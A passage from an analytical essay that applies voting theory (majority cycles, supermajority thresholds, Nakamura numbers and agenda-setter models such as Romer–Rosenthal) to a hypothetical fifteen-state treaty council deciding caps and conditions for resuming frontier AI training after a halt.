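A later experiment is more relevant to a council that would revisit the cap every year. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), committees made several decisions over time, using two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences. Their choices moved away from the unbeatable point as the experiment went on. Again, whether an unbeatable point existed made no noticeable difference to how people behaved. The 2016 experiment makes it harder to predict where a council that meets repeatedly would settle, though neither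 result suggests chaos.

### How many dimensions there really are

McKelvey's theorem matters here only if governments' views on the cap, the conditions and the date can vary independently, and they may not. If governments disagree mainly about how dangerous frontier training is, those that want a low cap will also want strict inspection and a late start. Nearly all of the disagreement would then fall along one axis from permissive to cautious, and the median state's preferred package would win.

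Legislatures often come close to voting along a single dimension. According to Grofman, one dimension accounts for about 85 percent of roll-call voting patterns in the US Congress. He thinks politicians adopt a liberal or conservative position partly because it is easy to explain, and then have to vote consistently because party activists are watching. Even an issue with no obvious connection to left or right, like the killing of baby seals, comes to be associated with one side. Competition between two parties strengthens the pattern. Miller and Godfrey cite research in which two dimensions are often enough to describe parliaments and electorates.

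An international council would have no parties. If its members sided with either the United States or China, their votes might still fit a single axis, but that axis would reflect allegiance and might have little to do with caution about resuming training.

The invented packages run from permissive to cautious in the order A, B, C and then the halt. The rankings of the states with leading developers and the security-first states fit this order. The ranking of the states without frontier developers does not, because they like C best but prefer A to B, even though B is closer to C. If C did not offer them shared access to compute, they would probably rank A first, then B, C and the halt. A would then beat each of the other options by 10 votes to 5, and the order of the votes would no longer matter.

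The cycle therefore depends on the term that allocates computing power, not on how cautious the council should be. Terms that divide resources are especially likely to cause cycles. Palfrey notes that when a committee divides a fixed sum by majority vote, every division can be beaten by another. With three equal blocs, two can always gain by taking from the third. Governments might agree on a single scale of caution and still cycle among proposals for dividing compute, access to models or seats on the inspectorate.

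The best way to find out whether governments' preferences lie along a single axis would be to ask them to rank complete packages, including odd combinations such as a low cap with weak inspection and an early start. If a government's preferred cap reliably predicted its views on inspection and timing, that would be evidence for a single axis. A stricter test would check whether every set of three packages contains one that no state ranks last of the three. If so, and if no state was indifferent between packages, majorities on a fifteen-state council could not cycle. A good average fit would not be enough to rule out a cycle, because ten of the invented council's fifteen states fit the axis perfectly and the other five are enough to create one.

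## The view that a high enough threshold settles the matter

The invented council's three packages cycle when ten votes are enough and stop cycling when the threshold is eleven. If some threshold prevented cycles for any packages and any governments, the drafters of a halt treaty could adopt it and worry much less about who controls the agenda. Economists have looked for such a threshold since the 1970s. Their best-known answer is 64 percent, but it holds only for some populations of voters.

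If voters can have any preferences, only a unanimity rule is certain to prevent cycles. Suppose fifteen states rank fifteen packages. Each state puts the package with its own number first and continues in numerical order, returning to package 1 after package 15. State 2, for example, ranks package 2 first and package 1 last. Every state except state 2 then prefers package 1 to package 2. Package 2 beats package 3 by the same margin of 14 to 1, and so on until package 15 beats package 1, so even a 93 percent threshold would not stop the cycle.

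Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) started from this problem in *On 64%-Majority Rule* and showed that a much lower threshold is enough if voters' attitudes are sufficiently alike.

### What Caplin and Nalebuff proved

Their definition of a social consensus has two parts, one of which concerns how each voter compares packages. Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, trace this part to what Jean-Michel Grandmont called intermediate preferences in 1978. If two states both prefer package A to package B, any state whose position lies between theirs must also prefer A. States that prefer the package closer to their ideal point meet this condition. For any two packages, a straight line, or a flat surface in three dimensions, then separates the states that prefer one from those that prefer the other.

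The other part requires the ideal points to fill a convex region, meaning one without holes or dents, and their density to be concave. That is, the density halfway between any two places in the region must be at least the average of the densities at those places. Ideal points may thin out towards the edges, but they can't form separate clusters.

Caplin and Nalebuff concluded in 1988 that a 64-percent rule eliminates all cycles when voters meet both conditions. Their 1991 paper, *Aggregation and Social Choice*, gave conditions under which the mean voter's favourite package is unbeatable at that threshold. The mean voter's ideal point is the average of all voters' ideal points in each dimension. They present the 1991 result as the multidimensional counterpart of Black's one-dimensional result.

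The 1991 theorem covers many more distributions than the 1988 one. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, describe the distributions it covers as σ-concave, which roughly means that the density becomes concave after a suitable transformation, such as taking its logarithm. Bell-shaped distributions therefore qualify. The proof uses a theorem by András Prékopa and Christer Borell. If we cut the region into parallel slices and count the voters in each, their theorem limits how lopsided the counts can be, and therefore how few voters can lie on one side of the mean.

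This limit also explains why cycles disappear. Any straight cut through the mean leaves at least 36.8 percent of the voters on each side. If more than 63.2 percent prefer A to B, fewer than 36.8 percent are on B's side of the dividing line, so the mean must be on A's side, and a voter located there would also prefer A. Every win above 63.2 percent therefore agrees with that voter's ranking. Since the ranking is consistent, a chain of such wins can never lead back to where it started.

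### Where the 64 percent comes from

Suppose the voters' ideal points fill a triangle evenly and the package in force is at the triangle's centre of mass. A rival package very close to it wins the voters on its side of a line that passes almost through the centre. The rival wins the most votes when that line is parallel to one side of the triangle and the rival lies between the line and that side.

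The centre of mass is two thirds of the way from any corner to the opposite side. The line therefore cuts off a smaller triangle whose height and width are each two thirds of the original's, so its area is (2/3)², or 4/9, of the whole. The other 5/9 of the voters, about 55.6 percent, are on the rival's side. No rival can win a larger share against the central package, so a threshold above 55.6 percent makes that package unbeatable.

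With three dimensions, a pyramid with a triangular base replaces the triangle. Its centre of mass is three quarters of the way from a corner to the opposite face, so the smaller piece has (3/4)³ of the volume, or 42.2 percent, and the rival can win 57.8 percent. In m dimensions, the largest share a rival can win is

1 − (m/(m+1))^m.

The formula gives 50 percent for one dimension, 55.6 for two and 57.8 for three. As the number of dimensions grows, it approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 percent. *Majority Stable Production Equilibria* (Crès 2000) gives this limit as the Caplin–Nalebuff bound. The 64 percent in the title is the limit rounded up.

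These figures are exact for an even spread. If the density is concave but uneven, the share can reach the figure for one more dimension. Suppose states differ only over the cap, and the number of states rises steadily from none at the lowest cap to a maximum at the highest. The mean is then two thirds of the way up, and 5/9 of the states lie above it, so a slightly higher cap could win 55.6 percent of the vote against the mean. The median state's favourite would still be unbeatable under a 50-percent rule, but the theorem is about the mean. A 64-percent threshold is high enough in all these cases.

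The result is attractive for a treaty because the number of dimensions hardly matters. Negotiators could add clauses on chip exports, model access or inspectors' powers without having to raise the threshold each time.

### Three blocs do not form a smooth population

The Caplin–Nalebuff threshold of 64 percent comes to 9.6 votes on a council of fifteen, so a proposal would need ten. Each package in the invented council's cycle wins exactly ten, so the threshold does not break the cycle.

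The triangle helps show why. If the three blocs are at its corners, with nobody in between, and the package in force is again at the centre, a rival a short distance towards one side is closer to the blocs at both ends of that side. The rival wins ten of the fifteen votes, or 66.7 percent, compared with at most 55.6 percent when voters are spread evenly across the triangle.

The gaps between the blocs cause this, not the small number of states. Halfway between two blocs, the density of voters is zero, well below the average of the densities at the two ends. Three blocs of five million voters each would divide in the same proportions, and a full conference of 150 parties would have the same problem if the parties voted in three equal groups.

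If the fifteen states had more varied views, a lower threshold might be enough to make a package unbeatable. If their ideal points were equally spaced around a circle, no straight line through the centre would have more than eight of them on one side, so the package at the centre would be unbeatable at nine votes. Two councils of the same size, voting on the same two issues, could therefore need different thresholds, one nine votes and the other eleven.

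Clusters don't always produce cycles, because Caplin and Nalebuff's conditions are sufficient to prevent cycles but not necessary. If eight states wanted one package and seven wanted another, the distribution would violate their condition just as badly. But the larger camp's favourite would be unbeatable under simple majority, and neither camp could impose anything on the other if ten votes were required. The harmful pattern is three or more camps that lie in different directions, none of them large enough to block a change alone.

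### Thresholds that hold for any spread

Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found that if packages vary in m dimensions and a proposal needs more than m/(m+1) of the votes, an unbeatable package always exists, wherever the ideal points lie. At any lower threshold, some set of preferences leaves every package beatable. A council of fifteen would therefore need a threshold of eight votes for one dimension, eleven for two and twelve for three.

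Greenberg's theorem still requires that the possible packages form a convex, closed and bounded set, and that each state's preferences be continuous and convex. Preferences are continuous if a tiny change in a package never causes a sudden jump in how much a state likes it. They are convex if a compromise between two acceptable packages is also acceptable. A government that could accept either national audits or foreign inspectors, but not a mixture of the two, would not have convex preferences.

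The three blocs at the corners of a triangle are the worst case in two dimensions. Crès and Ünver explain why the bound can't be lower. If a package lies outside the triangle, all fifteen states prefer the nearest point on the triangle's edge. If it lies inside, the two blocs at the ends of any side prefer the nearest point on that side, so ten votes are always available against the package. In three dimensions, the worst case has four blocs at the corners of a pyramid. On a council of fifteen, these might have four, four, four and three members. Any three blocs would have at least eleven votes and could agree to move a package towards their face of the pyramid, so the threshold would have to be twelve to prevent this.

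The fifteen-member draft treaty requires two thirds for carve-outs, which is exactly ten votes. This would permit a cycle among three equal blocs, since any two of them together have ten votes. Requiring "more than two thirds" would raise the threshold to eleven and prevent the cycle. On a council of sixteen, both wordings would require eleven votes.

A related measure, named after Kenjiro Nakamura, works for any voting rule, including one with vetoes or unequal votes. Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey (2019), in *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals*, define the Nakamura number as the smallest number of winning coalitions (groups with enough votes to pass a proposal) that have no member in common. At ten votes, each pair of blocs is a winning coalition, and no state belongs to all three pairs, so the number is three. At eleven votes, each winning coalition leaves out at most four states.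 Three coalitions together leave out at most twelve, so at least three states belong to all three. Four coalitions can leave out everyone, so the number is four.

A shared member prevents a cycle because no state's ranking is circular. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, a state in all three winning coalitions would have to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. So no cycle can form among fewer options than the Nakamura number. When packages vary continuously, there is always an unbeatable one if the number of dimensions is at least two less than the Nakamura number.

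| Votes required out of 15 | Nakamura number | Most options that can never cycle | Most dimensions with a guaranteed unbeatable package | States needed to keep the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 11 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 13 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 14 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 2 |
| 15 | None | Any number | Any number | 1 |

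Raising the threshold from eight votes to ten does not strengthen the guarantee, but it lets six states instead of eight keep the halt in force. Eleven is the first threshold to make a difference, and it is enough for the invented council's actual rankings. Because the council has four options, including the halt, a guarantee for every possible ranking would take twelve votes.

Terms that divide computing power need a much higher threshold. Dividing a fixed stock of compute among fifteen states involves fourteen dimensions, since the last state's share is whatever remains. Greenberg's bound therefore requires more than fourteen votes, meaning all fifteen. Crès and Tvede consider this a limitation of Greenberg's approach, because with many dimensions the voters must be almost unanimous to change anything.

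If one state has a veto, every winning coalition includes it, and there is no Nakamura number. At least one package, the vetoing state's favourite, is then unbeatable, whatever the number of dimensions. Scher and colleagues' two-member council could therefore never produce a cycle.

### Why many groups may need less

Thresholds this high are rare. Crès and Ünver observe that constitutions and corporate charters very seldom require more than 70 percent, even though the organisations they govern decide many issues at once. They think Greenberg's worst case is unlikely and that Caplin and Nalebuff's work supports this view.

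They add an argument based on ideology's tendency to reduce many issues to a few dimensions. They start from Greenberg's worst case, with one voter at each corner of a many-dimensional pyramid, and project the voters onto a few ideological dimensions chosen at random. As the number of issues grows, the projected ideal points become almost perfectly symmetrical, so the mean voter's favourite is almost certain to be unbeatable under simple majority.

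This makes the worst case much less alarming for a large electorate with many separate opinions, but it is less reassuring for a council. In Crès and Ünver's model, the number of voters grows with the number of issues, so the projection averages over many independent positions. Three blocs remain three points under any projection, and they form a triangle unless they fall on a single line. Crès and Ünver also concede that there may be more ideological dimensions than usual. For France's 2005 referendum on the European constitution, for example, they needed a second axis, from national sovereignty to federalism, to explain splits within parties, and a third for the place of religion. Governments arguing about a halt might likewise divide over danger, sovereignty and access to compute.

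Tovey (1991), in *The Instability of Instability*, defends simple majority on different grounds. He supposes that voters accept a new package only if it improves on the current one by at least some small amount, perhaps because change has drawbacks of its own. He also assumes that voters are drawn from a centred distribution, which has a point such that any straight line missing it leaves less than half of the distribution on the side away from that point. As the number of voters grows, the probability that an unbeatable package exists approaches 1, however small the required improvement and however many dimensions there are. Several other small changes to the model have the same effect, such as a ban on proposals nearly identical to the status quo.

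Tovey doubts that real groups are perfectly centred, so he also considers groups that aren't. In a large population, he finds, an outcome is stable if the minimum gain voters require before backing a change exceeds the radius of the distribution's yolk, the smallest circle that meets every median line. If we apply the same idea directly to three blocs, an even smaller minimum may be enough. Suppose the blocs are at the corners of an equilateral triangle and the package in force is at the centre. The best offer to any two blocs is the midpoint of the side between them, which is about 13 percent closer to each. If states don't think a gain of that size is worth the trouble, the central package survives even though ten votes could in principle defeat it.

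Uncertainty can have the same effect as a cost of change. In one of Crès and Tvede's models, voters don't know exactly how a package will turn out, and they switch only if the worst version of the new package is better than the best version of the old one. For three voters whose ideal points form a triangle with every angle under 120 degrees, some package is unbeatable under simple majority once this uncertainty reaches about 7 percent of a package's distance from a voter's ideal. Governments would probably be at least this unsure how well a new inspection system would work.

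Caution about change is probably the best reason to expect stability at ordinary thresholds, and it doesn't require governments to be numerous or evenly spread. But like the status quo bias Grofman describes, it could also keep the halt in place when most governments would slightly prefer another package.

### A stable package still has to be chosen

Schofield, Grofman and Feld (1988), in *The Core and the Stability of Group Choice in Spatial Voting Games*, showed that two-thirds and three-quarters rules are stable when there are only a few dimensions. They describe unbeatable outcomes as those that "once in place cannot be overturned". Theorems of this kind do not explain how a package gets into place, and there may be very many unbeatable packages.

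To find the unbeatable packages, we can use a result that Martin and colleagues credit to Donald Saari. If each state prefers whichever package is closer to its ideal point, the unbeatable packages are those that lie within the area spanned by the ideal points of each winning coalition. At ten votes, any two blocs of five can win, and their ideal points span only one side of the triangle. The three sides have no point in common, so no package is unbeatable and the council can't settle on one. At eleven votes, a winning coalition needs members from all three blocs, so it spans the whole triangle. Every package in the triangle is then unbeatable, and the council could be stuck with any of them.

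The same thing happens more gradually in one dimension. Suppose fifteen states vote only on the cap. State 1's ideal is one step above the halt, state 2's is two steps above it, and so on up to state 15. If a change needs eight votes, only a cap of eight steps is unbeatable. If it needs eleven, every cap from five to eleven steps is unbeatable, because fewer than eleven states want a higher cap and fewer than eleven want a lower one.

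Which of these caps the council adopts depends on the first proposal. Starting from the halt, any cap below ten steps can pass, because states 5 to 15 all prefer it to the halt. A first proposal of five steps would pass and become permanent, and so would one of nine. A cap of eleven steps would be just as stable, but the council could not reach it from the halt through any series of votes, because state 5 would have to support every increase and eleven steps is further from its ideal than the halt is.

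The outcome also depends on the starting point. If the council had started with a limit of sixteen steps instead of a halt, states 1 to 11 would have supported a reduction to eleven. The same fifteen governments, voting under the same rule, could never have reached that cap from the halt. Under simple majority, an eight-step cap could have passed from either starting point, and no later vote could have replaced it.

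A high threshold can also make the halt unbeatable. Under an eleven-vote rule, five states that prefer the halt to every available package are enough to keep it, and under a thirteen-vote rule three are enough. A high threshold chosen to prevent cycles therefore makes resumption easier to block, which supporters of the halt may consider an advantage. The invented council has no such group of states, so an eleven-vote rule would let either B or C replace the halt and would then protect whichever passed first from being replaced.

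Some statistical evidence for high thresholds has the same weakness. Balasko and Crès (1997), in *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles*, considered all the ways a population's rankings might be distributed and found that cycles become rare at thresholds above 53 percent. Tovey (1997), in *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*, analysed the same model and found that cycles become rare at any threshold above one half as the number of options grows. He calls the reason "disappointing": in that model, it becomes rare for either of two packages to reach the threshold against the other. Cycles disappear because almost nothing can pass, so we can learn little from this evidence about whether a council would find a good package.

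A package that no alternative can beat may still fail to beat some of them in a direct vote. With an odd number of voters and simple majority, it usually beats them all. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, study an even number of voters, which a fifteen-member council could have if one member were absent. They had already shown that at least one rival can then avoid losing to the unbeatable package, for example by tying with it. The new paper shows that a finite series of majority votes can still lead from any starting package to the unbeatable one, provided that it is the only unbeatable package, it is not on the edge of the range of possible packages, and voters always prefer the option closer to their ideal.

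The route depends on pairs of voters whose ideal points lie on opposite sides of the unbeatable package. A proposal that moves the current package straight towards the line through one pair's ideal points pleases both members of that pair and at least one member of every other pair, which is enough for a majority. An agenda setter can bring the council close to the unbeatable package by alternating between the lines through two pairs, and a spiral of further proposals completes the route.

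Bhattacharya and Ciardiello prove that such a route exists, but not that members would propose the necessary steps. Their result also rarely applies, because an unbeatable package is unusual under simple majority. Tovey's 1991 calculations for two dimensions imply that, if voters' ideal points are placed randomly, the probability that one exists is at most about 22 percent with 14 voters and below 1 percent with 22. A higher threshold makes unbeatable packages more common but removes the route between them, because once the council has adopted one, no vote can move it to another.

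Voting mistakes might eventually move a council away from a poor starting point. *The Evolution of Collective Choice Under Majority Rule* studies voters who occasionally vote against their own preferences. If one package would beat every other under simple majority, then as mistakes become rare, that package is the most likely long-run outcome, whatever the starting point and for every threshold from simple majority to unanimity.

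But the long run could be very long. Suppose eight states prefer the best package to the current one, the threshold is eleven, and each state votes the wrong way 1 percent of the time. For the best package to pass, at least three of the other seven states would have to vote the wrong way at once, which would happen about once in 30,000 votes. Even then, the invented council would not benefit, because none of its packages beats all the others. In any council that votes a few times a year, the first unbeatable package to pass would probably stay in force until governments changed their minds.

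## The view that the proposer settles the matter

Who makes the first offer matters a great deal if the first package to pass is likely to last. In the fifteen-member draft treaty, only the Director-General may propose a change to the cap. Economists have worked out how far a sole proposer can push voters who are free to refuse, and found almost no limit in some circumstances.

### One offer, take it or leave it

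*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and makes the voters a single offer. If a majority rejects it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets in advance. The median voter can't hold out for a better budget because nobody else may propose one.

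The same reasoning applies to a vote on the compute cap alone. If the halt is at zero and a state's ideal cap is x steps above it, a cap of p steps is |p − x| away from the ideal, while the halt is x away. The state prefers the new cap when |p − x| is less than x, so it would accept any p between 0 and 2x. If each step is a tenfold increase, a state whose ideal is 10^25 FLOP would accept a cap of almost 10^26 rather than keep a halt at 10^24.

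In the earlier example, fifteen states have ideals one to fifteen steps above the halt. Under simple majority, a proposer who wants the highest possible cap needs the votes of states 8 to 15, and state 8 will accept anything below sixteen steps. The proposer can therefore get almost twice the median state's ideal. All fifteen states would prefer a cap of fifteen steps to that outcome, but none of them may propose it. Similarly, in one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, the fallback is so bad that voters approve a budget every one of them would like to cut.

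A higher threshold restrains this proposer. If a change needs q votes, the least enthusiastic state whose vote the proposer needs is state 16 − q, so the limit is 2(16 − q) steps. That is 16 steps at eight votes, 10 at eleven and 2 at fifteen. An automatic increase in the cap when no proposal passes also restrains the proposer. If the treaty set that increase at s steps, state 8 would have less to fear from a failed vote, and the limit under simple majority would fall from 16 to 16 − s. If s were 8, the proposer could get no increase beyond the automatic one.

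Romer and Rosenthal proved a more general version. As long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget the official can get and may increase it. In their example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for a new one, even though the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. Similarly, the more a government suffers under a halt, the worse the terms it will accept for leaving it.

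The limit is 2x only if a state minds a cap that is too high exactly as much as one that is too low by the same amount. Some governments may think that a cap one step too high risks a catastrophe, while a cap one step too low means only some lost economic growth, so they would refuse even caps well below 2x.

A cautious proposer has just as much control. If the Director-General's ideal is three steps, a proposal of three steps passes with the votes of states 2 to 15. Twelve of those states want more than three steps, but they can't propose it.

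An expiry date can let the proposer use the same threat again. In the 1970s, the US Congress considered a bill to cut waste by requiring every federal programme to be reauthorised at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal thought it might instead strengthen the agencies, because a Congress unwilling to let an important programme's budget drop to zero would have to accept whatever budget the agency proposed. A resumption package would have the same weakness if the halt returned after two years unless the council renewed the package.

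### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their model on school districts in Oregon. Each district could raise a certain amount in tax without asking its voters, roughly

base × 1.06^(t − 1916),

where t is the current year and the base depends on what the district spent in 1916. By 1978, the formula had multiplied the base by about 37. Some districts had a large base, while many could raise nothing at all without a vote. School officials in the 1970s obviously could not change what their predecessors had spent in 1916, which makes the formula useful for a test. If officials controlled the outcome, districts with a small base should spend more than similar districts with a large one, because their voters faced a worse fallback. If the median voter's wishes decided the budget, the base should make no difference.

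The real votes were more complicated than the model. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) report in *If at First You Don't Succeed* that the fallback was often too low to run the schools, but officials whose budget failed could return to the voters a limited number of times. They could also learn from a defeat how much the voters would accept. Romer and Rosenthal (1979) had already extended their model to a series of elections and to uncertain turnout in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*.

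The evidence mostly supports the model, especially for large districts. *Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996) covers Oregon districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986. The large districts used low fallback budgets and implicit threats to close schools, and got more spending than the median voter wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found a similar difference among 544 New York districts in 1975–76 in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*. Officials in large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small districts spent closer to what the median voter wanted.

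The most convincing evidence comes from a change in the fallback. From 1987 through 1990, an Oregon district whose budget failed could still spend at least as many dollars as in the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to threaten voters into approving large budgets, even though officials still had the sole right to propose them.

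School elections probably favour the official making the proposal more than treaty votes do. Unlike thousands of voters facing a superintendent, fifteen governments can negotiate with the proposer, and any one of them can gain a reputation for toughness by refusing.

### A flying club chooses its aircraft

An agenda setter may be able to steer a group without writing any of the proposals. In 1977, Michael Levine and Charles Plott described how they had tried this on their large flying club, which was about to vote on how many aircraft to have and which types. They ordered the questions so that the members' votes would lead to the fleet the two of them preferred, and the club chose that fleet.

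Suppose the chair of the invented council asks about one term at a time, and each state votes for the answer that keeps its favourite package available. If the chair asks about the start date first, ten states choose six months, which eliminates C, and A then beats B by ten votes to five. If the chair asks about the cap first, ten states choose 10^25 FLOP, which eliminates A, and B then beats C. The chair can't produce C this way, because the first question would have to eliminate B alone, and B has no single term that the other two both lack.

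States that look ahead would vote differently. If the chair asked about the date first, the security-first states would foresee that A would beat B, so they would vote for 24 months to get C instead. If the chair asked about the cap first, the result would be A. The order still matters, but a chair who misjudged how the states would vote could end up with the wrong package.

One meeting of one club is weak evidence for a general rule. No other club with the same members voted in a different order, so we can't be sure how much the agenda affected the result. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) think control of the agenda is enough to control the decision "within a range of circumstances", but add that nobody yet knows how wide the range is.

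### A setter who responds to each vote

McKelvey's agenda setter can lead a majority anywhere only if voters never look ahead. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that voters who look ahead can limit the setter's power. If she has to announce all her proposals in advance, she can reach only packages that the starting package does not cover.

Few chairs have to announce their whole agenda in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. In each round, she proposes a replacement for the current policy, and a majority accepts or rejects it. The number of rounds is fixed, and only the policy in place after the last one takes effect. She can't commit to later proposals, so the voters expect her to do whatever suits her best at each stage.

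Their main example has four policies and can arise with three voters. The setter does not vote.

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

Suppose z is the current policy. One majority prefers y to z, another prefers x to y, and another prefers w to x. But all three voters prefer z to w, so the setter could not get w passed in a single vote against z.

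The proposer does better with three rounds. In each round, she proposes her favourite among the policies that would beat the current one in a straight vote. The table shows the final outcome for each current policy and number of rounds remaining.

| Current policy | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

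With one round left, voters compare the proposal with the current policy. With two rounds left and z as the current policy, the setter proposes y. If the voters accept it, she will replace y with x in the last round. If they reject it, she will propose y again and it will pass. They are therefore choosing between x and y as the final policy, and voters 1 and 2 prefer x, so they vote for y now.

With three rounds left, she again proposes y. The final outcome will be w if y passes and x if it fails. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so y passes. The same two voters then pass x in the second round and w in the third.

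The setter ends up with her favourite policy, even though every voter would rather have kept z. The voters could keep z if all three promised to reject every proposal, but voters 2 and 3 would break that promise in the last round, when they could have y, which they both prefer to z. Voter 1 likes y least, and so has good reason not to trust them.

If the setter had to fix her agenda in advance, the best outcome she could get would be x, by proposing x first and y second. Voters would accept x because rejecting it would lead to y, and x would then survive the second vote. In this case, she gains more from being free to adapt her proposals than from being able to commit to them.

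### When the setter can always find an improvement

Ali and colleagues call a choice manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both she and a majority strictly prefer. They prove that, when there are finitely many policies and nobody is indifferent between any two, a setter with enough rounds gets her favourite from every starting point if and only if the choice is manipulable. One round fewer than the number of policies is always enough, so three rounds suffice in the example.

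A few changes to the majorities can break the condition. Suppose majorities preferred x to w, x to z and w to y. The setter could then move the group from z to x in one vote, but no majority would leave x for w, and extra rounds wouldn't help her. She would do better if she could commit to proposing w first and y second, because voters would accept w to avoid y. But without that commitment they reject w, because they know she would then propose x, which she prefers to y.

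The invented council's four options are manipulable for a setter who shares any one bloc's ranking. Suppose the council has already adopted C, two rounds remain, and the setter ranks the packages as the states with leading developers do. She proposes B. If it passes, she will replace it with A in the last round, and if it fails, she will get it passed in that round anyway. The states without frontier developers like C best and B only third, but they vote for B now because they prefer ending up with A to ending up with B.

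### Why three dimensions are enough

A list of four options leaves out most possible packages. When packages can vary continuously, Ali and colleagues show that a setter with enough rounds can get as close as she likes to her ideal, again only if the choice is manipulable. In the spatial model under simple majority, the choice is almost always manipulable when there are three or more dimensions. A package of cap, conditions and date has three dimensions if governments' views on them vary independently.

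The proof starts from any package other than the setter's ideal. A line joins the package to her ideal, and a plane passes through the package at right angles to that line. If the setter moves the package a short way along the plane, she loses almost nothing. For example, if the package is 10 units from her ideal, a sideways move of 0.1 leaves it 10.0005 units away. She can then move it 0.01 towards her ideal, which more than makes up for the loss.

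In two dimensions, a majority almost always likes some sideways move. For there to be no such move, the states' positions would have to balance around the package with something like the exact symmetry that Plott described. If the setter keeps the second move small enough, the states that liked the sideways move still gain overall. She and a majority then both prefer the new package.

With only two dimensions, the plane shrinks to a line, which always has a median. If the package is already there, no sideways move can win a majority, so the setter can get stuck. In two dimensions, manipulability always fails when her ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideals span. In one dimension, she can't improve on any package between her ideal and the median voter's, so even with many rounds she can get no more than Romer and Rosenthal's official gets with one offer. If all disagreement about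 a halt ran along a single line from permissive to cautious, she would gain nothing by responding to each vote.

This gives the setter a reason to combine issues. If the council were debating only the cap and the date, she could gain by reopening the inspection terms, even if she was already happy with them. The Director-General's power to propose changes to safeguards as well as the cap may already allow this.

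Ali and colleagues assume that no four ideal points, including the setter's, lie on one plane. Three blocs of five identical states violate this condition, but the setter may not need it. If any two blocs can pass a proposal, she can always find a change that benefits her and two of the blocs, provided her ideal is off the plane through the blocs' three ideals. The same is true if she shares one bloc's ideal and the three ideals don't lie on a line. Under an eleven-vote rule, she would need all three blocs for every change, and policy could get stuck well short of her ideal.

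The three-dimensional result also guarantees only that some number of rounds is enough, and doesn't give a small number that is always enough. If states will accept only tiny changes at each vote, a setter who wants a large change may need a great many votes. The proof also assumes that every state prefers whichever of two packages is closer to its ideal. Ali and colleagues cite a related result by John Duggan and Zizhen Ma, which allows many other kinds of preference but requires four dimensions.

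According to the theorem, fifteen governments that almost agree with one another could end up with a package far outside the range any of them wants, because the chair wants it. That seems unlikely. Voters in the model cannot dismiss the setter, whereas ten votes on the draft treaty's Council are enough to recall the Director-General. But a weaker claim has some real-world support. Ali and colleagues cite work by Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler, who found that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy.

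### Side payments and the number of rounds

A setter who can add side payments to a package, such as money, compute or access to markets, needs far fewer rounds. Ali and colleagues require two conditions. First, benefits must be at least partly transferable, so that whenever one state has more than its worst possible outcome, a new package can take something from it and make everyone else better off. Second, only what others hold, or waste, can limit the setter's gains. If both conditions hold, the choice is manipulable under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto.

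If a proposal needs q of n votes to pass, the setter can lose up to n − q votes in any one round and still win. She needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, to get her favourite outcome from any starting point.

| Votes required out of 15 | States the setter can do without | Rounds that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 11 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 3 | 5 |
| 13 | 2 | 8 |
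| 14 | 1 | 15 |
| 15 | 0 | No number |

To see where the formula comes from, suppose fifteen states hold equal shares of a stock of compute and a proposal needs twelve votes. In each round, the setter can propose to take three states' shares for herself and leave the other twelve alone. After five rounds, she holds all the compute.

States that look ahead can foresee this, but most of them gain nothing by resisting. If they reject the first proposal, the setter can still take everything from twelve states in the four remaining rounds, leaving only three with anything. Those twelve lose everything whether they accept or reject the proposal, and the setter needs only twelve votes to pass it.

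The result therefore depends on how states vote when they are indifferent to the outcome. Ali and colleagues allow indifferent states to vote against the setter, but require each to break the same tie the same way every time. If states can be less consistent, there are equilibria in which the setter gets less. Several governments might save themselves by voting no unpredictably when they had nothing left to lose, though one government that voted no on principle in that position might not.

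The numbers in the last column equal the Nakamura numbers for these thresholds, as Ali and colleagues point out for voting rules of this kind in general. When votes can cycle only among many options, the setter also needs many rounds. So a higher threshold protects the voters mainly by slowing the setter down, though the delay may be short. The fifteen-member draft lets the Council vote 24 hours after a proposal, so three rounds could take three days and fifteen rounds about two weeks.

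Side payments are harder to arrange in a halt treaty than in this example. A council can reallocate compute, money and market access, but it can't transfer one state's safety from a catastrophe to another. A state can also withdraw from a treaty, so the setter can't take more from it than membership is worth to it. Under the fifteen-member draft, sharing compute would probably require an amendment, so the Director-General would lack the setter's strongest tool.

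### What a veto changes

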